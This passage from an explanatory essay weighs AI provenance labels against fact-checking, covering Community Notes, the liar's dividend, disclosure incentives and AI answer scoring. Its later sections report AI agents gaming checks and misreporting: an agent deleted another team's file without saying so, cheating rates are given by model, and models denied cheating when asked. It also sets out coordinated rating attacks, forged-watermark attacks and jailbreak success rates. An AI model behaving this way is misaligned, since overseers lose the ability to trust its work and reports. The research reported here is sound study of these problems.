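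Evidence from real platforms is more mixed than evidence from surveys. Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe a study which found that warning labels on Twitter (now X) had no overall effect on how people interacted with posts. However, labels that explained the problem or added context could reduce interaction, and a good Community Note both explains the problem and adds context.

*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no evidence that a note deters the person it corrects from posting misleading content again. The corrected accounts' later posts drew fewer replies, mainly in the first week, but the overall change in reposts was not significant. These results cover only later posts, so a note could still slow the spread of the post it appears on.

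The earlier a note appears, the more it can slow a post's spread. Suppose, for illustration, that a note halves all sharing after it appears. If 20% of the sharing has already happened, the note prevents 40% of the total. If 80% has already happened, it prevents only 10%. Community Notes on X took an average of two weeks to appear in 2025, so many probably appeared after much of the sharing had happened.

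An AI label can reach every viewer because software can attach it at upload. In Wittenberg and colleagues' first experiment, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 SD and "False" lowered it by 0.23 SD. At those rates, a "False" label on a misleading AI image reduces belief across the whole audience more than an AI label seen by everyone only if at least 61% of viewers see the "False" label. Altay and Gilardi measured a larger gap between the two labels for headlines, which lowers the threshold to about 29%. A fact-check that reaches only the last fifth of the audience would fall below both thresholds.

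## Which approach is harder to game?

Slow or patchy checking helps anyone who posts a falsehood, including people who believe it. Someone who sets out to deceive can also study the rules first and pick the easiest way around them.

Suppose a city is calm, and an agitator wants the rest of the country to believe it is full of rioters. If the only rule is that AI content must carry a label, the agitator can generate a video with a tool that adds no mark, or hope that the mark gets lost after upload. The agitator can also post genuine footage of a riot somewhere else with a false caption, which needs no AI label and costs almost nothing. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) points out that even a valid signed history does not verify the event.

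If the only rule bans false claims, fact-checkers can reject both the AI video and the recycled footage. The agitator might then post something true, such as "Police arrested 60 people in the city last night", and leave out that 60 is normal for a Saturday. Or they might stay vague ("Nobody will show you what is happening downtown"), claim to be joking, post before anyone can check, or organise people to rate the corrections.

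| Option | Provenance labels only | Truth judgements only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI fake without a working mark** | Avoids the label | Checkers can reject it | Checkers can reject it |
| **Genuine footage, false caption** | No label applies | Checkers can reject it | Checkers can reject it |
| **Genuine footage with a forged AI mark** | Gets a wrong label | No AI label to exploit | Gets a wrong label until someone corrects it |
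| **True but misleading claim** | No label applies | Often escapes | Often escapes |
| **Vague claim or supposed joke** | No label applies | Hard to rule on | Hard to rule on |
| **Posting before checkers respond** | Little gain if labels are automatic | Gains hours or days | Gains hours or days, unless an AI label applies |
| **Organised raters** | No ratings to influence | Can promote or block a note | Can promote or block a note |
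| **Cheapest option left** | Genuine footage, false caption | True but misleading claim, or a quick lie | The same, without marked AI content |

Provenance labels alone are the easiest to game, because a deceiver can avoid them by not using AI. Truth judgements leave no equally simple way to keep a lie going for months, but some lies only have to last an afternoon, such as a false report on election day that polling stations have closed. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites an average delay of 26 hours before notes appeared on X in the years up to January 2025. DDIA's average for 2025 is much longer, at two weeks, but even a 26-hour delay is too long to correct the false report about polling stations in time.

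Using both approaches makes it harder to deceive people with a quick AI fake, because software can attach a label at upload. It does little to stop other methods, such as vague claims and supposed jokes, but these two have their own limits. A post too vague for a fact-checker to test gives readers less to believe, and a joke that everyone recognises deceives nobody. A deceiver therefore gains most from claiming satire as an excuse after someone has objected.

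### True but misleading content

Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, estimated how much true but misleading content can matter. They studied 13,206 links about vaccines that people shared on Facebook in the United States during the COVID-19 vaccine rollout in 2021. Experiments with 18,725 participants measured how such content changed people's intention to get vaccinated, and crowdsourced ratings and machine learning extended the estimates to the other links. The researchers then weighted each link's effect by its number of views:

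total effect = effect on each person who sees it × number of views

Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation were more persuasive per view than unflagged vaccine-sceptical links, but few people saw the flagged ones. According to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report from an infectious-disease research centre, flagged links lowered the intention to get vaccinated by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user, while unflagged links lowered it by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. If an unflagged link was half as persuasive per view as a flagged one (an invented figure), unflagged links would have needed about 92 times as many views to produce that gap.

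One of the most viewed links was a true story in a reputable newspaper about a doctor who died shortly after receiving a COVID-19 vaccine. According to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), it had several times as many views as all the flagged COVID-19 links combined. Jennifer Allen gives a similar example from the 2020 US election, when the most popular story on Facebook was about military ballots found in the trash. The story was true, but the headline didn't mention that there were only nine ballots, seven of them for Donald Trump.

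The study shows how large the gap in fact-checking was, not how often deceivers exploited it, since these publishers may not have been trying to deceive anyone. It also doesn't show that fact-checking failed. Few people saw the flagged links, perhaps partly because Facebook reduced the reach of posts that fact-checkers rated false. The estimates concern intentions, not actual vaccinations, and VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* notes that they cover only links, not videos, photos or text that users posted directly.

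A link's effect depended most on how strongly it implied that vaccines endanger health. A platform could base a harm rule on that feature, but the rule would also cover accurate reporting on real side effects. A milder response is to add a note with context. For the story about the doctor, the note could give the number of people of the same age who die in an ordinary week. Allen suggests involving users in moderation. Community Notes already lets contributors correct posts that are true but misleading, though deceivers would then target the people who rate the notes.

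### Organised raters

Community Notes is harder to flood than a simple vote because a note needs support from people who usually disagree. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether a coordinated group could fake that agreement. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes at X.

In simulations using X's public ratings up to January 2025, fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push up to 10.7% of the notes with below-median scores over the threshold for display. Notes close to the threshold were the most vulnerable. None of the notes that scored low enough to count as "Not Helpful" could be pushed over it with so few ratings. Under simple assumptions, manipulating one note would cost about $30.

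This estimate covers only the core of the algorithm. X also looks for accounts with suspiciously similar ratings, and a bad note that gets displayed attracts new raters who can vote it down again. After the research, X also began recalculating a note's score using only ratings it had asked contributors to give, and it doesn't display the note if that score differs too much from the original. In the researchers' cost model, limiting each note to a random 1% of eligible raters would multiply the cost by about 100, to roughly $3,000.

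A deceiver may want to hide a good note more than display a bad one. Truong and colleagues tested this kind of attack by running X's published algorithm on simulated ratings from 10,750 raters. When about 20% of the raters marked down every helpful note from one political side, none of that side's helpful notes appeared, while the other side's notes were unaffected. A hostile group making up 5% to 19% of raters could hide 90% of the notes it targeted, depending on how polarised the honest raters were and which notes they chose to rate.

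Those shares represent a lot of people. X's public data contained about 1.15 million raters in June 2025, so 5% is about 58,000, though it could be fewer if many of those raters are no longer active. Both studies used simulations, so neither shows that anyone has done this on X, although Truong and colleagues cite reports of politically motivated down-rating.

A deceiver may not need to organise raters to keep a note hidden. In most of the simulations, more than 40% of helpful notes stayed hidden even when every rater was honest. Truong and colleagues also cite a study of real posts, in which 74% of the misleading posts that had an accurate note never displayed it. Organised raters can't sway professional fact-checking, because nobody votes on the verdict, but it covers far fewer posts.

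### Dismissing genuine evidence as fake

A deceiver may instead want people to disbelieve something true. A politician filmed saying something offensive can call the video a deepfake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call the benefit the politician gains from this the *liar's dividend*.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans to measure how much politicians gain by falsely calling true reports misinformation. Participants read or watched a report of a real scandal, and some then read a made-up denial from the politician. For written reports, a denial that stressed how hard it is to know what is true raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations compared with no response, and one that blamed political opponents raised it by 0.21. In one of the studies, according to Brookings' *Watch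 out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, the share of participants who opposed the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%, and even supporters of the other party became less negative about the politician.

Falsely claiming that a genuine video was fake mostly failed. Only one of four tests found a gain, in late 2022, for a statement that blamed opponents. But video generators have improved greatly since then, so people may now find such a claim easier to believe.

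A later experiment did find an effect for video. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) describes a study from early 2024 with 182 participants, mostly students. They saw a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring their words, along with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 after the deepfake claim, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology.

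The size of that gap is hard to interpret because no participants saw the clip without a response. An apology accepts the evidence, so it may have lowered the ratings by itself. The experiment therefore supports the claim that lying works better than apologising more strongly than the claim that it works better than silence. Grohmann and colleagues also estimated that about a sixth of the gap (0.20 of 1.22 points) came from people believing that the clip was fake.

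In court, falsely claiming that a real recording is fake may help a defendant even if nobody believes it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a commander who faces a video of an unlawful order and says that someone cloned the voice. The claim can still have procedural value, presumably because prosecutors must spend time and money answering it.

Someone could make such lies more convincing by forging a provenance label that marks the genuine video as AI-made. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) call this a "reversal" attack in the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a term that covers making authentic content look synthetic or synthetic content look authentic. A wrong label could do harm, since participants in Clark and Lewandowsky's bribery experiment relied less on a genuine confession after a mistaken deepfake warning.

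Young and colleagues recommend that public checking tools consider showing only results they can validate with high confidence, such as a signed record that software recovers through a watermark. They also want the tools to show which parts of a picture someone edited. Attackers can use a public watermark detector too, so the report calls for extra safeguards before companies open one to everyone. Community Notes has a similar problem. X publishes its code and ratings so that outsiders can find weaknesses, but some outsiders may want to exploit those weaknesses.

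Under the truth-judging approach, a fact-checker can answer the liar by looking for other recordings of the event or speaking to people who were there. Schiff and colleagues found in one experiment that a fact-check could eliminate the politician's gain.

### Why would anyone disclose AI use?

People who follow disclosure rules may lose some of their audience. Germani and Spitale cite research finding that people often see AI-assisted art and writing as less authentic, which leads many artists and authors to hide how they worked. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* identifies 18 platforms with rules on disclosing or labelling AI content. Thirteen of them also describe ways of identifying it themselves, while the other five may depend largely on users being honest.

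Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, model a creator's decision whether to disclose AI use. Suppose AI-made content is worth 1 to the audience without a label and *f*, a number between 0 and 1, with an honest label. If the creator hides the AI use, the platform detects it with probability *β*. If the platform detects it, the audience values the content at *f* × *k*, where *k* is a further discount for dishonesty, and the platform imposes a penalty *p*.

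value of disclosing = *f*

value of hiding = (1 − *β*) + *β*(*fk* − *p*)

The creator does better by disclosing when

*f* > (1 − *β* − *βp*) / (1 − *βk*)

With a detection rate of 60%, a *k* of 0.8 and no penalty, the threshold is 0.4/0.52, or about 0.77. Creators should therefore disclose only if the label reduces the content's value to them by less than 23%. A penalty of 0.2 lowers the threshold to 0.54. Raising the detection rate to 90%, with no penalty, lowers it to 0.36.

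For the agitator, *f* is close to zero, because a video of a fake riot is useless once viewers know AI made it. At a 60% detection rate, the agitator would still gain by hiding the use of AI unless the penalty was more than two-thirds of the video's full value. A teacher who animates a diagram loses much less from a label and is far more likely to disclose.

Voluntary labels fall mainly on honest people. If creators disclosed AI use on 80% of 900 harmless AI posts and 5% of 100 deceptive ones, 725 posts would be labelled, only 5 of them deceptive. Of the 275 unlabelled AI posts, 95 would be deceptive. Viewers who took the label as a reason for doubt would mostly doubt harmless AI posts and overlook most of the deceptive ones.

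A platform could raise the penalty, but Wu and colleagues find that once AI content is valuable enough, the platform earns most with no penalty, because exposing hidden AI use makes popular posts less valuable. Disclosure rules also reduce creators' total profit in the model. These results are theoretical, and a legal duty to label could change a platform's incentives.

Platforms can give creators less reason to hide how they made a post by not ranking labelled posts lower, as Wittenberg and colleagues suggested for process labels. They can also label posts automatically, as they increasingly do, so that they rely less on creators' honesty. But automatic labelling still misses posts by a deceiver who has chosen a tool that doesn't mark its output. Truth judgements avoid this particular problem because a fact-checker doesn't need the author to admit anything.

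### Signing genuine content

Supporters of provenance can reply that the system should reward honest people instead of asking them to accept a penalty. If a photojournalist's camera signs each picture, viewers have a reason to trust the picture. The agitator has nothing to declare but lacks a trusted signature.

Suppose there are 1,000 genuine recordings of newsworthy events and 100 convincing fakes. If nobody signs anything, 9% of the recordings are fake. If 90% of the genuine ones carry a trusted signature and none of the fakes do, viewers can accept 900 recordings with much more confidence. But half of the 200 unsigned recordings are fake.

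The liar's dividend would probably shift in the same way. A politician would find it harder to dismiss a broadcaster's signed video, but easier to dismiss a bystander's clip from an old phone. The chance that an unsigned clip like the bystander's is fake has risen from 9% to 50%, even though the bystander has done nothing different.

New devices would help only if their signatures are reliable. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera can't provide high-confidence provenance, and that manufacturers need to build secure hardware into the device. People who can't afford such a device would still be doubted. The report recommends that the industry work on media literacy and on how tools display results, so that people don't dismiss authentic recordings merely because they lack provenance.

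Others could sign their recordings but may be afraid to. Content Credentials don't require a name, but someone who films police violence may still worry that a certificate, a time or a location could identify them. Microsoft has released an open-source prototype of more private ways to sign. Until such methods are widely available, a witness in danger may have to either risk being traced or leave the recording unsigned, which makes it easier to dismiss.

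## Should AI outputs be traced to their origin or checked for truth?

Someone who asks ChatGPT whether a medicine is safe in pregnancy already knows that AI wrote the answer, so a label reading "AI-generated" is no use to them. It would help them more to know which model wrote it and which sources it used. If the model worked as an *agent*, carrying out a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser, a record of those steps would help too. These details can show where to look for a mistake, or how likely one is, but they can't establish whether the answer is right.

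### Does the cited source support the claim?

Many chatbots add links to their answers. *Attribution* is whether the cited source supports the claims in the answer. A checker measures it in four steps.

1. Split the answer into separate factual claims.
2. Open the source cited for each claim.
3. Decide whether the source supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it.
4. Divide the number of supported claims by the total.

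Language models can do this faster than people can by hand. Suppose a chatbot makes four claims about an old road bridge, each with a link.

| Claim in the answer | Cited page | Fact | Attribution | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **It opened in 1931** | 1931 | 1913 | Pass | Fail |
| **It is 240 metres long** | No length given | 240 metres | Fail | Pass |
| **Engineers strengthened it in 2019** | 2019 | 2019 | Pass | Pass |
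| **It carries 9,000 vehicles a day** | 6,000 | 6,000 | Fail | Fail |

The local history page has two digits swapped in the opening year, and the chatbot copied the mistake. The answer scores 50% for attribution and 50% for truth, but only one claim passes both tests. To discover that the year is wrong, a checker needs a source other than the cited page, such as the council's records.

Attribution therefore has the same limit as a signed manifest, which shows who signed statements but not whether they are true. It also has a similar advantage, because the checker doesn't need to know anything about bridges and a reader who doubts the answer can repeat the test by opening the link.

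An AI may have written the mistaken page. In *Towards an Agent-First Web*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) warn of a loop in which AI systems write from pages that other AI systems wrote, so that the text moves further from anything a person knew. They propose a signed history for web pages that records, on a four-level scale, how closely people supervised the text. If two pages disagreed about the bridge, a chatbot could then prefer the one people had supervised more closely. But careful people make mistakes too, and publishers would have to be honest about how closely they supervised the text.

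### How AI assistants handled the news

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tested how well AI assistants answer questions about the news. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages.

According to the summary of EBU (2025), professional journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31% of answers, while 20% had major accuracy problems. At least 11% of the answers therefore had a serious sourcing problem without a major accuracy problem, so the two can occur separately in practice, as they do in the bridge example.

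Bad attribution can also hurt the source. In their full report, the EBU and BBC express particular concern about answers that attribute an incorrect claim to a publisher. A reader who later learns that the claim was wrong may blame the publisher for something it never said.

Gemini had a significant sourcing problem in 72% of its answers, compared with fewer than 25% for each of the other assistants. A reader in 2025 would have learned more from the assistant's name than from a notice that AI had written the answer.

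The assistants were improving. ASIS, an association for security professionals, reports that 37% of answers had significant problems, down from 51% in an earlier BBC study of questions about the BBC's own news. In the larger study, 81% of answers had at least one problem, including minor ones. The EBU was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. AI has changed so much since October 2025 that these percentages are a poor guide to current assistants.

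### Scoring an answer for factuality

A *factuality score* estimates how much of an answer is correct, regardless of what the answer cites. An evaluator can compare the claims with an answer key, which works well but only for questions that someone has already settled. A web search covers newer claims but also picks up mistakes published online. The evaluator can also ask the model the same question several times and check whether its answers agree, because invented details tend to vary. This method needs no outside source, but it misses any mistake that the model makes every time.

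Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, combined web searches with repeated questions. They call the result *provenance density*, although it measures the evidence behind a text and takes no account of who or what wrote it:

*D* = (1 − *P*) × tanh(*E* / 5)

*E* is the total evidence for the text's claims. The function tanh maps it to a range from 0 to 1, so one or two citations can't produce a perfect score. To find *P*, the software asks the model the question five times and calculates what share of the ten pairs of answers contradict each other.

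Each claim contributes to *E* as follows:

evidence for a claim = (sum over its sources of reputation × match³)^1.2

Reputation is 1 for sites such as government pages, Wikipedia and major news outlets, 0.1 for sites such as Reddit, and 0.5 for everything else. The match is the share of the claim's distinctive capitalised words, mostly names, that appear in the search result. Cubing it penalises weak matches, so a source that contains half of these words counts only an eighth as much as one that contains them all.

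Suppose a text makes two claims, and three reputable sources fully match each one. Each claim contributes 3^1.2 ≈ 3.74, so *E* ≈ 7.5. If all five answers agree, the text scores about 0.90. If the answers in four of the ten pairs contradict each other, the score falls to 0.54.

Although the formula is called a density, it doesn't divide by the number of claims, so the text could add ten claims with no evidence and still score 0.90. The software also matches names without checking whether the source agrees with the claim, so a page that debunks a myth about Napoleon's height could count as evidence for the myth.

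### Showing readers the evidence

Zhang and colleagues tested the display separately from the calculation. They recruited 81 people online and gave each three short passages, about silk, matcha tea and quantum computing. Some passages were accurate. Others were fluent but made up, with details such as a Chinese "Hua Dynasty" that never existed. Each participant read one passage with no label, one with a "Made with AI" banner and one beside a panel showing how many of the passage's claims had evidence, such as "5 / 5". They rated each passage from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual).

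| What participants saw | Invented passages | Accurate passages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No label** | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| **"Made with AI" banner** | 5.04 | 6.70 | +1.66 |
| **Evidence panel** | 3.93 | 8.08 | +4.15 |

Without a label, participants could not tell the invented passages from the accurate ones. The gap was 1.82 standard deviations with the panel and 0.68 with the banner. One participant said the banner "seemed like a warning vs being informative", which fits the earlier experiments in which people took AI labels as a reason for doubt.

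But Zhang and colleagues set the panel by hand to show full evidence for accurate passages and none for invented ones, so it worked much like an error-free fact-check. The experiment shows that people will use such a verdict, but it does not show that software can supply one.

The topics also complicate the comparison, because participants saw the panel beside an invented passage only when the subject was matcha, and the banner above one only when it was quantum computing. Some of the differences may therefore come from how plausible each passage sounded. This may explain why the banner appeared to help, since it was on both accurate and invented passages and so gave no information about which were true.

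The results were much less encouraging when Zhang and colleagues tested the actual calculation on 200 answers from GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model. 150 of the questions came from a set that invites common misconceptions, and 50 concerned recent events. A larger model judged 41 of the answers to be false. The table shows how often a randomly chosen correct answer would get a better score than a randomly chosen false one, where chance alone would give 50%.

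| Scoring method | All 200 answers | 50 answers on recent events |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence alone** | 47% | 28% |
| **Consistency alone** | 60% | 92% |
| **Both combined** | 54% | 72% |

Only three of the answers on recent events were false, so the last column is very uncertain. The main result is that the amount of evidence did not indicate whether an answer was true. Zhang and colleagues explain that a search can find plenty of support for a false claim if the misconception is popular or the facts are changing. While Indonesia was moving its capital, for example, searches returned strong evidence for competing answers, and the consistency check lowered the score.

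I would not take this as a verdict on attribution in general, since matching names is a crude substitute for reading the source.

 A method that tested whether each source supports the claim might do better.

Even an accurate score would have practical problems. Each check took 17 to 26 seconds on average, too slow for a live conversation. Answers about recent events scored lower than answers about settled knowledge (0.64 against 0.79), so accurate breaking news could look doubtful just because few pages cover it yet. Zhang and colleagues also warn that people could inflate scores with spoofed domains or pages written to rank well in searches.

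### Screening outputs for harm

AI companies also screen what their models write for harm. An *output classifier* checks an answer, often while the model is still writing it, and can stop the answer if it seems likely to break a rule. Accuracy can make such an answer more harmful, since correct instructions for making a nerve agent are more dangerous than garbled ones. Knowing where the instructions came from doesn't help much, because they would be just as dangerous if a chemist had written them.

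A classifier can miss harmful answers, block harmless ones and make the model more expensive to run. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives figures for all three. In an automated test with 10,000 attempts to obtain prohibited material, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate for ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

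A later version, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), runs a check that takes little computing on every conversation and sends only suspicious ones to a classifier that takes more. It needed about a fortieth of the computing that fully checking every conversation would take, and refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. That would be 500 refusals in a million harmless conversations, compared with 3,800 extra refusals at the earlier rate.

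The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, has more recent figures for misses. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards is 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, it is 5.7% and 6.2%. These figures cover all of a model's safeguards together, including its training to refuse. Interpreting them also requires a false-refusal rate, because a model that refused every question would score 0%.

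### Which model did the work?

Gray Swan also measures *reward hacking*, in which an agent satisfies the check on its work without properly doing the job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

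The test covers 25 scenarios, with repeated runs of each. The share of runs in which the agent cheated varied enormously between models.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| **Claude Fable 5.2** | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| **Gemini 4 Neon** | Google | 8.0% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| **Gemini 4 Hydrogen** | Google | 18.6% |
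| **Grok 4.7** | xAI | 50.9% |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | Google | 62.8% |

All seven would carry the same "AI-generated" label. If the rates held in ordinary use, a manager with 1,000 finished tasks from each model could expect about 8 cheats from GPT-6.2 Astra and 628 from Gemini 3.8 Flash. The developer's name isn't enough either, because the rates for Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. A watermark that identifies only the company would leave out the exact version, which is the most useful part of the record.

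The ranking is less certain than it looks in the table. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, but it pays for the public ones itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy.

Rates also depend on the task. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that five OpenAI and Anthropic models tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs on cybersecurity tasks, according to a Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). Managers should therefore prefer figures from tasks similar to their own.

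### What did the agent do?

The same model can behave very differently depending on what it has just read. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A record of an output's origin therefore needs to include the messages the agent received as well as the name of the model.

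Keeping a record of what an agent did is more reliable than asking it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in the British tests cheated at least once, and that most would not admit it when asked. Researchers who read the models' written reasoning also missed some of the cheating. A log of the commands an agent ran and the sites it opened is better evidence, provided that the agent can't edit the log.

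A log provides evidence of what an agent did, but an evaluator still has to judge whether the agent broke the rules. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, built an AI tool to search the records of its past evaluations for cheating. People then confirmed each successful cheat the tool reported, though NIST, CAISI's parent agency, cautions that it may have missed others. In some cases, an agent had found information about the solution that would not have been available in the setting the test imitated. Opening a web page, for example, counts as cheating only if the task's rules forbid it.

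### When origin does not matter

Anyone can check that 83 × 97 = 8,051 by multiplying, no matter who found the two factors. A *proof checker* such as Lean does something similar for mathematical proofs. The author writes the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language, and the program accepts the proof only if each step follows from fixed rules.

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s, and OpenAI released another later that day. The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. As the grid grows, the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the determinant rises no faster than some fixed power of the grid's size. The proofs establish that no such limit holds for the permanent.

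Both proofs came with Lean versions. Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that this certifies their correctness well beyond what a journal would normally demand. Someone who distrusts both companies can run the check on their own computer without knowing which model wrote the proof or finding an expert to vouch for it. They still need to confirm that the theorem in the Lean file is the one they care about, but that is much less work than checking the proof.

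Lean can check a proof that nobody understands. The 372 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important statement about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reported that this proof had a Lean certificate, although almost none of the new proofs seemed to have been understood by a human yet. Some of the other results had no certificate, so readers had to wait for experts to check them or judge them by their origin, relying on the reputation of OpenAI and its model.

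An automatic check offers this kind of assurance only if it covers everything that matters. Lean checks every step of a proof, but tests of a computer program usually try a limited number of cases, so an agent can write code that passes those and fails on others. When Vaid told agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round.

### Work that only people can judge

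Few questions people ask chatbots have answers that Lean could check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on tasks with easily verified results and how well it performs on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers.

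METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found a similar gap. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. One reason for the gap is that developers can train models by rewarding correct answers in mathematics and coding, where software can check them, but this is harder when nobody can define success precisely. Models therefore tend to be weaker at work that is harder to check.

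Many tasks have some parts that software can check and others that need expert judgment. For a research paper, software can rerun the code and test whether the citations support the claims, but an expert has to decide whether the question was worth asking. Experts have limited time, and knowing which model wrote a paper can help them decide where to spend it.

Suppose a research institute receives 1,000 AI-written reports and has time to review 100. One model wrote 900 of them, and 2% of those contain a serious error. Another model wrote the remaining 100, and 40% of those contain one. That makes 58 flawed reports. If the institute picks 100 reports at random, about six of them will be flawed. If it reviews everything from the less reliable model, it will see 40 flawed reports, but the other 18 will go out unread.

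## Does labelling provenance keep institutions from becoming arbiters of truth?

An institute that reviews AI-written reports has to decide which ones are wrong. When a government or a platform makes such decisions about public debate, critics call it an arbiter of truth. Supporters of provenance labels hope to keep institutions out of that role, and their argument has three premises.

1. An institution can establish how content was made without judging what it says.
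2. An institution that reports only how content was made takes no side on whether it is true.
3. Readers who know how content was made can judge the rest for themselves.

According to Leibowicz, this argument appeals to lawmakers, who often focus on how content was manipulated because they don't want to give a few social media companies more control over how it is evaluated.

### Can an institution report origin without taking sides?

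An institution can usually establish where content came from without judging its message. Software that checks a watermark gives the same result whether a picture flatters a politician or humiliates them. But some laws, such as the EU's deepfake rule, require labels only on AI content that would mislead, so someone has to judge how viewers will understand it. Unmarked files are also difficult, because an investigator who dates a photograph by the weather or by damage to a building is already checking part of what it appears to show.

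The claim that labelling is neutral is weaker, because someone has to decide that AI use deserves a notice and that a staged photograph doesn't. Suppose two parties each publish 100 accurate advertisements. One has little money and makes 80 of them with AI, while the other hires film crews and uses AI for 10. If every label reduces belief in an advertisement by the same small amount, the poorer party's total loss is eight times as large, even though nobody has judged whether any of the advertisements are true.

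The wording matters as well. "AI-generated" and "Manipulated" can both be accurate, but "Manipulated" lowered belief more in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiment.

Someone must also decide whose signatures count, and C2PA does this by managing the list of trusted certificate issuers. Schellmann and colleagues warn that the large technology companies behind the standard may not share newsrooms' interests. Investigators have long asked social media companies to leave metadata attached to uploaded files, but the companies on C2PA's steering committee have chosen not to. Newsrooms sometimes send photographers into hostile places without C2PA cameras, for fear of surveillance. These photographers' pictures appear as unverified beside signed pictures from safer places.

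Even if the institution is neutral, its audience may not see it that way. Leibowicz notes that people often judge a label by who applied it. If a government correctly labels an opposition party's video as AI-made, the party's supporters may still take the label as an attack.

A supporter of labels can reply that these choices are general and made in advance. Whoever writes the rule "label every image from an AI generator" doesn't know which candidate tomorrow's images will embarrass, while an official who rules on a claim about the health minister knows who will benefit. Outsiders can also test a general rule for bias, for example by uploading matching AI images of politicians from both parties and counting the labels. Bias in rulings on single claims is harder to test because the claims differ in many ways.

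The right to appeal distinguishes the two approaches less clearly, because most of the laws in Abbas and colleagues' survey that let officials rule on truth also allow appeals. But whether AI made a picture, a typical question in an appeal about a label, is usually narrower than whether the government lied. The reply is therefore convincing for broad labelling rules, but less so with each exception that depends on what the content means.

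The premise about readers is the weakest. An AI label doesn't show whether the event in a video happened. Few readers can check that, and many take the label as a reason for doubt. According to Leibowicz, some industry participants at a March 2024 workshop held by Partnership on AI and the US standards agency NIST reported that most of the labels they had tested did more harm than good.

Labels can therefore spare an institution from judging whether content is true, but people will still want someone to judge. Leibowicz suggests letting readers choose whom to ask. TrustNet, a browser extension from computer scientists at MIT, lets anyone mark web pages as accurate or inaccurate, and shows each reader the judgements of people and sources they trust. No institution has the final word, but a reader who trusts only conspiracy theorists will see only their judgements.

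### Should officials ever rule on truth?

The main objection to having officials judge what is true is that they have a stake in the outcome. The Indian fact-checking unit that the Bombay High Court rejected would have ruled on claims about the Indian government. Abbas and colleagues find that laws of this kind commonly let a minister or an agency decide first, with courts reviewing the decision on appeal. A mistake made during an election campaign may therefore not be corrected until after the vote.

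Officials can also be wrong in good faith. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that COVID-19 was man-made, and in May it stopped because the origin of the virus was under renewed investigation. People could still make the claim elsewhere in those months, but a state that made the same mistake could suppress it on every platform.

Some questions, however, have a clear answer and a deadline, such as what time the polls close. Societies also routinely rely on official findings of fact. Courts decide whether a company lied to investors, and regulators decide whether a medicine does what its maker claims. Some countries apply this model to elections. Abbas and colleagues cite Brazil, where a 2019 resolution put the Electoral Court in charge of dealing with false electoral information.

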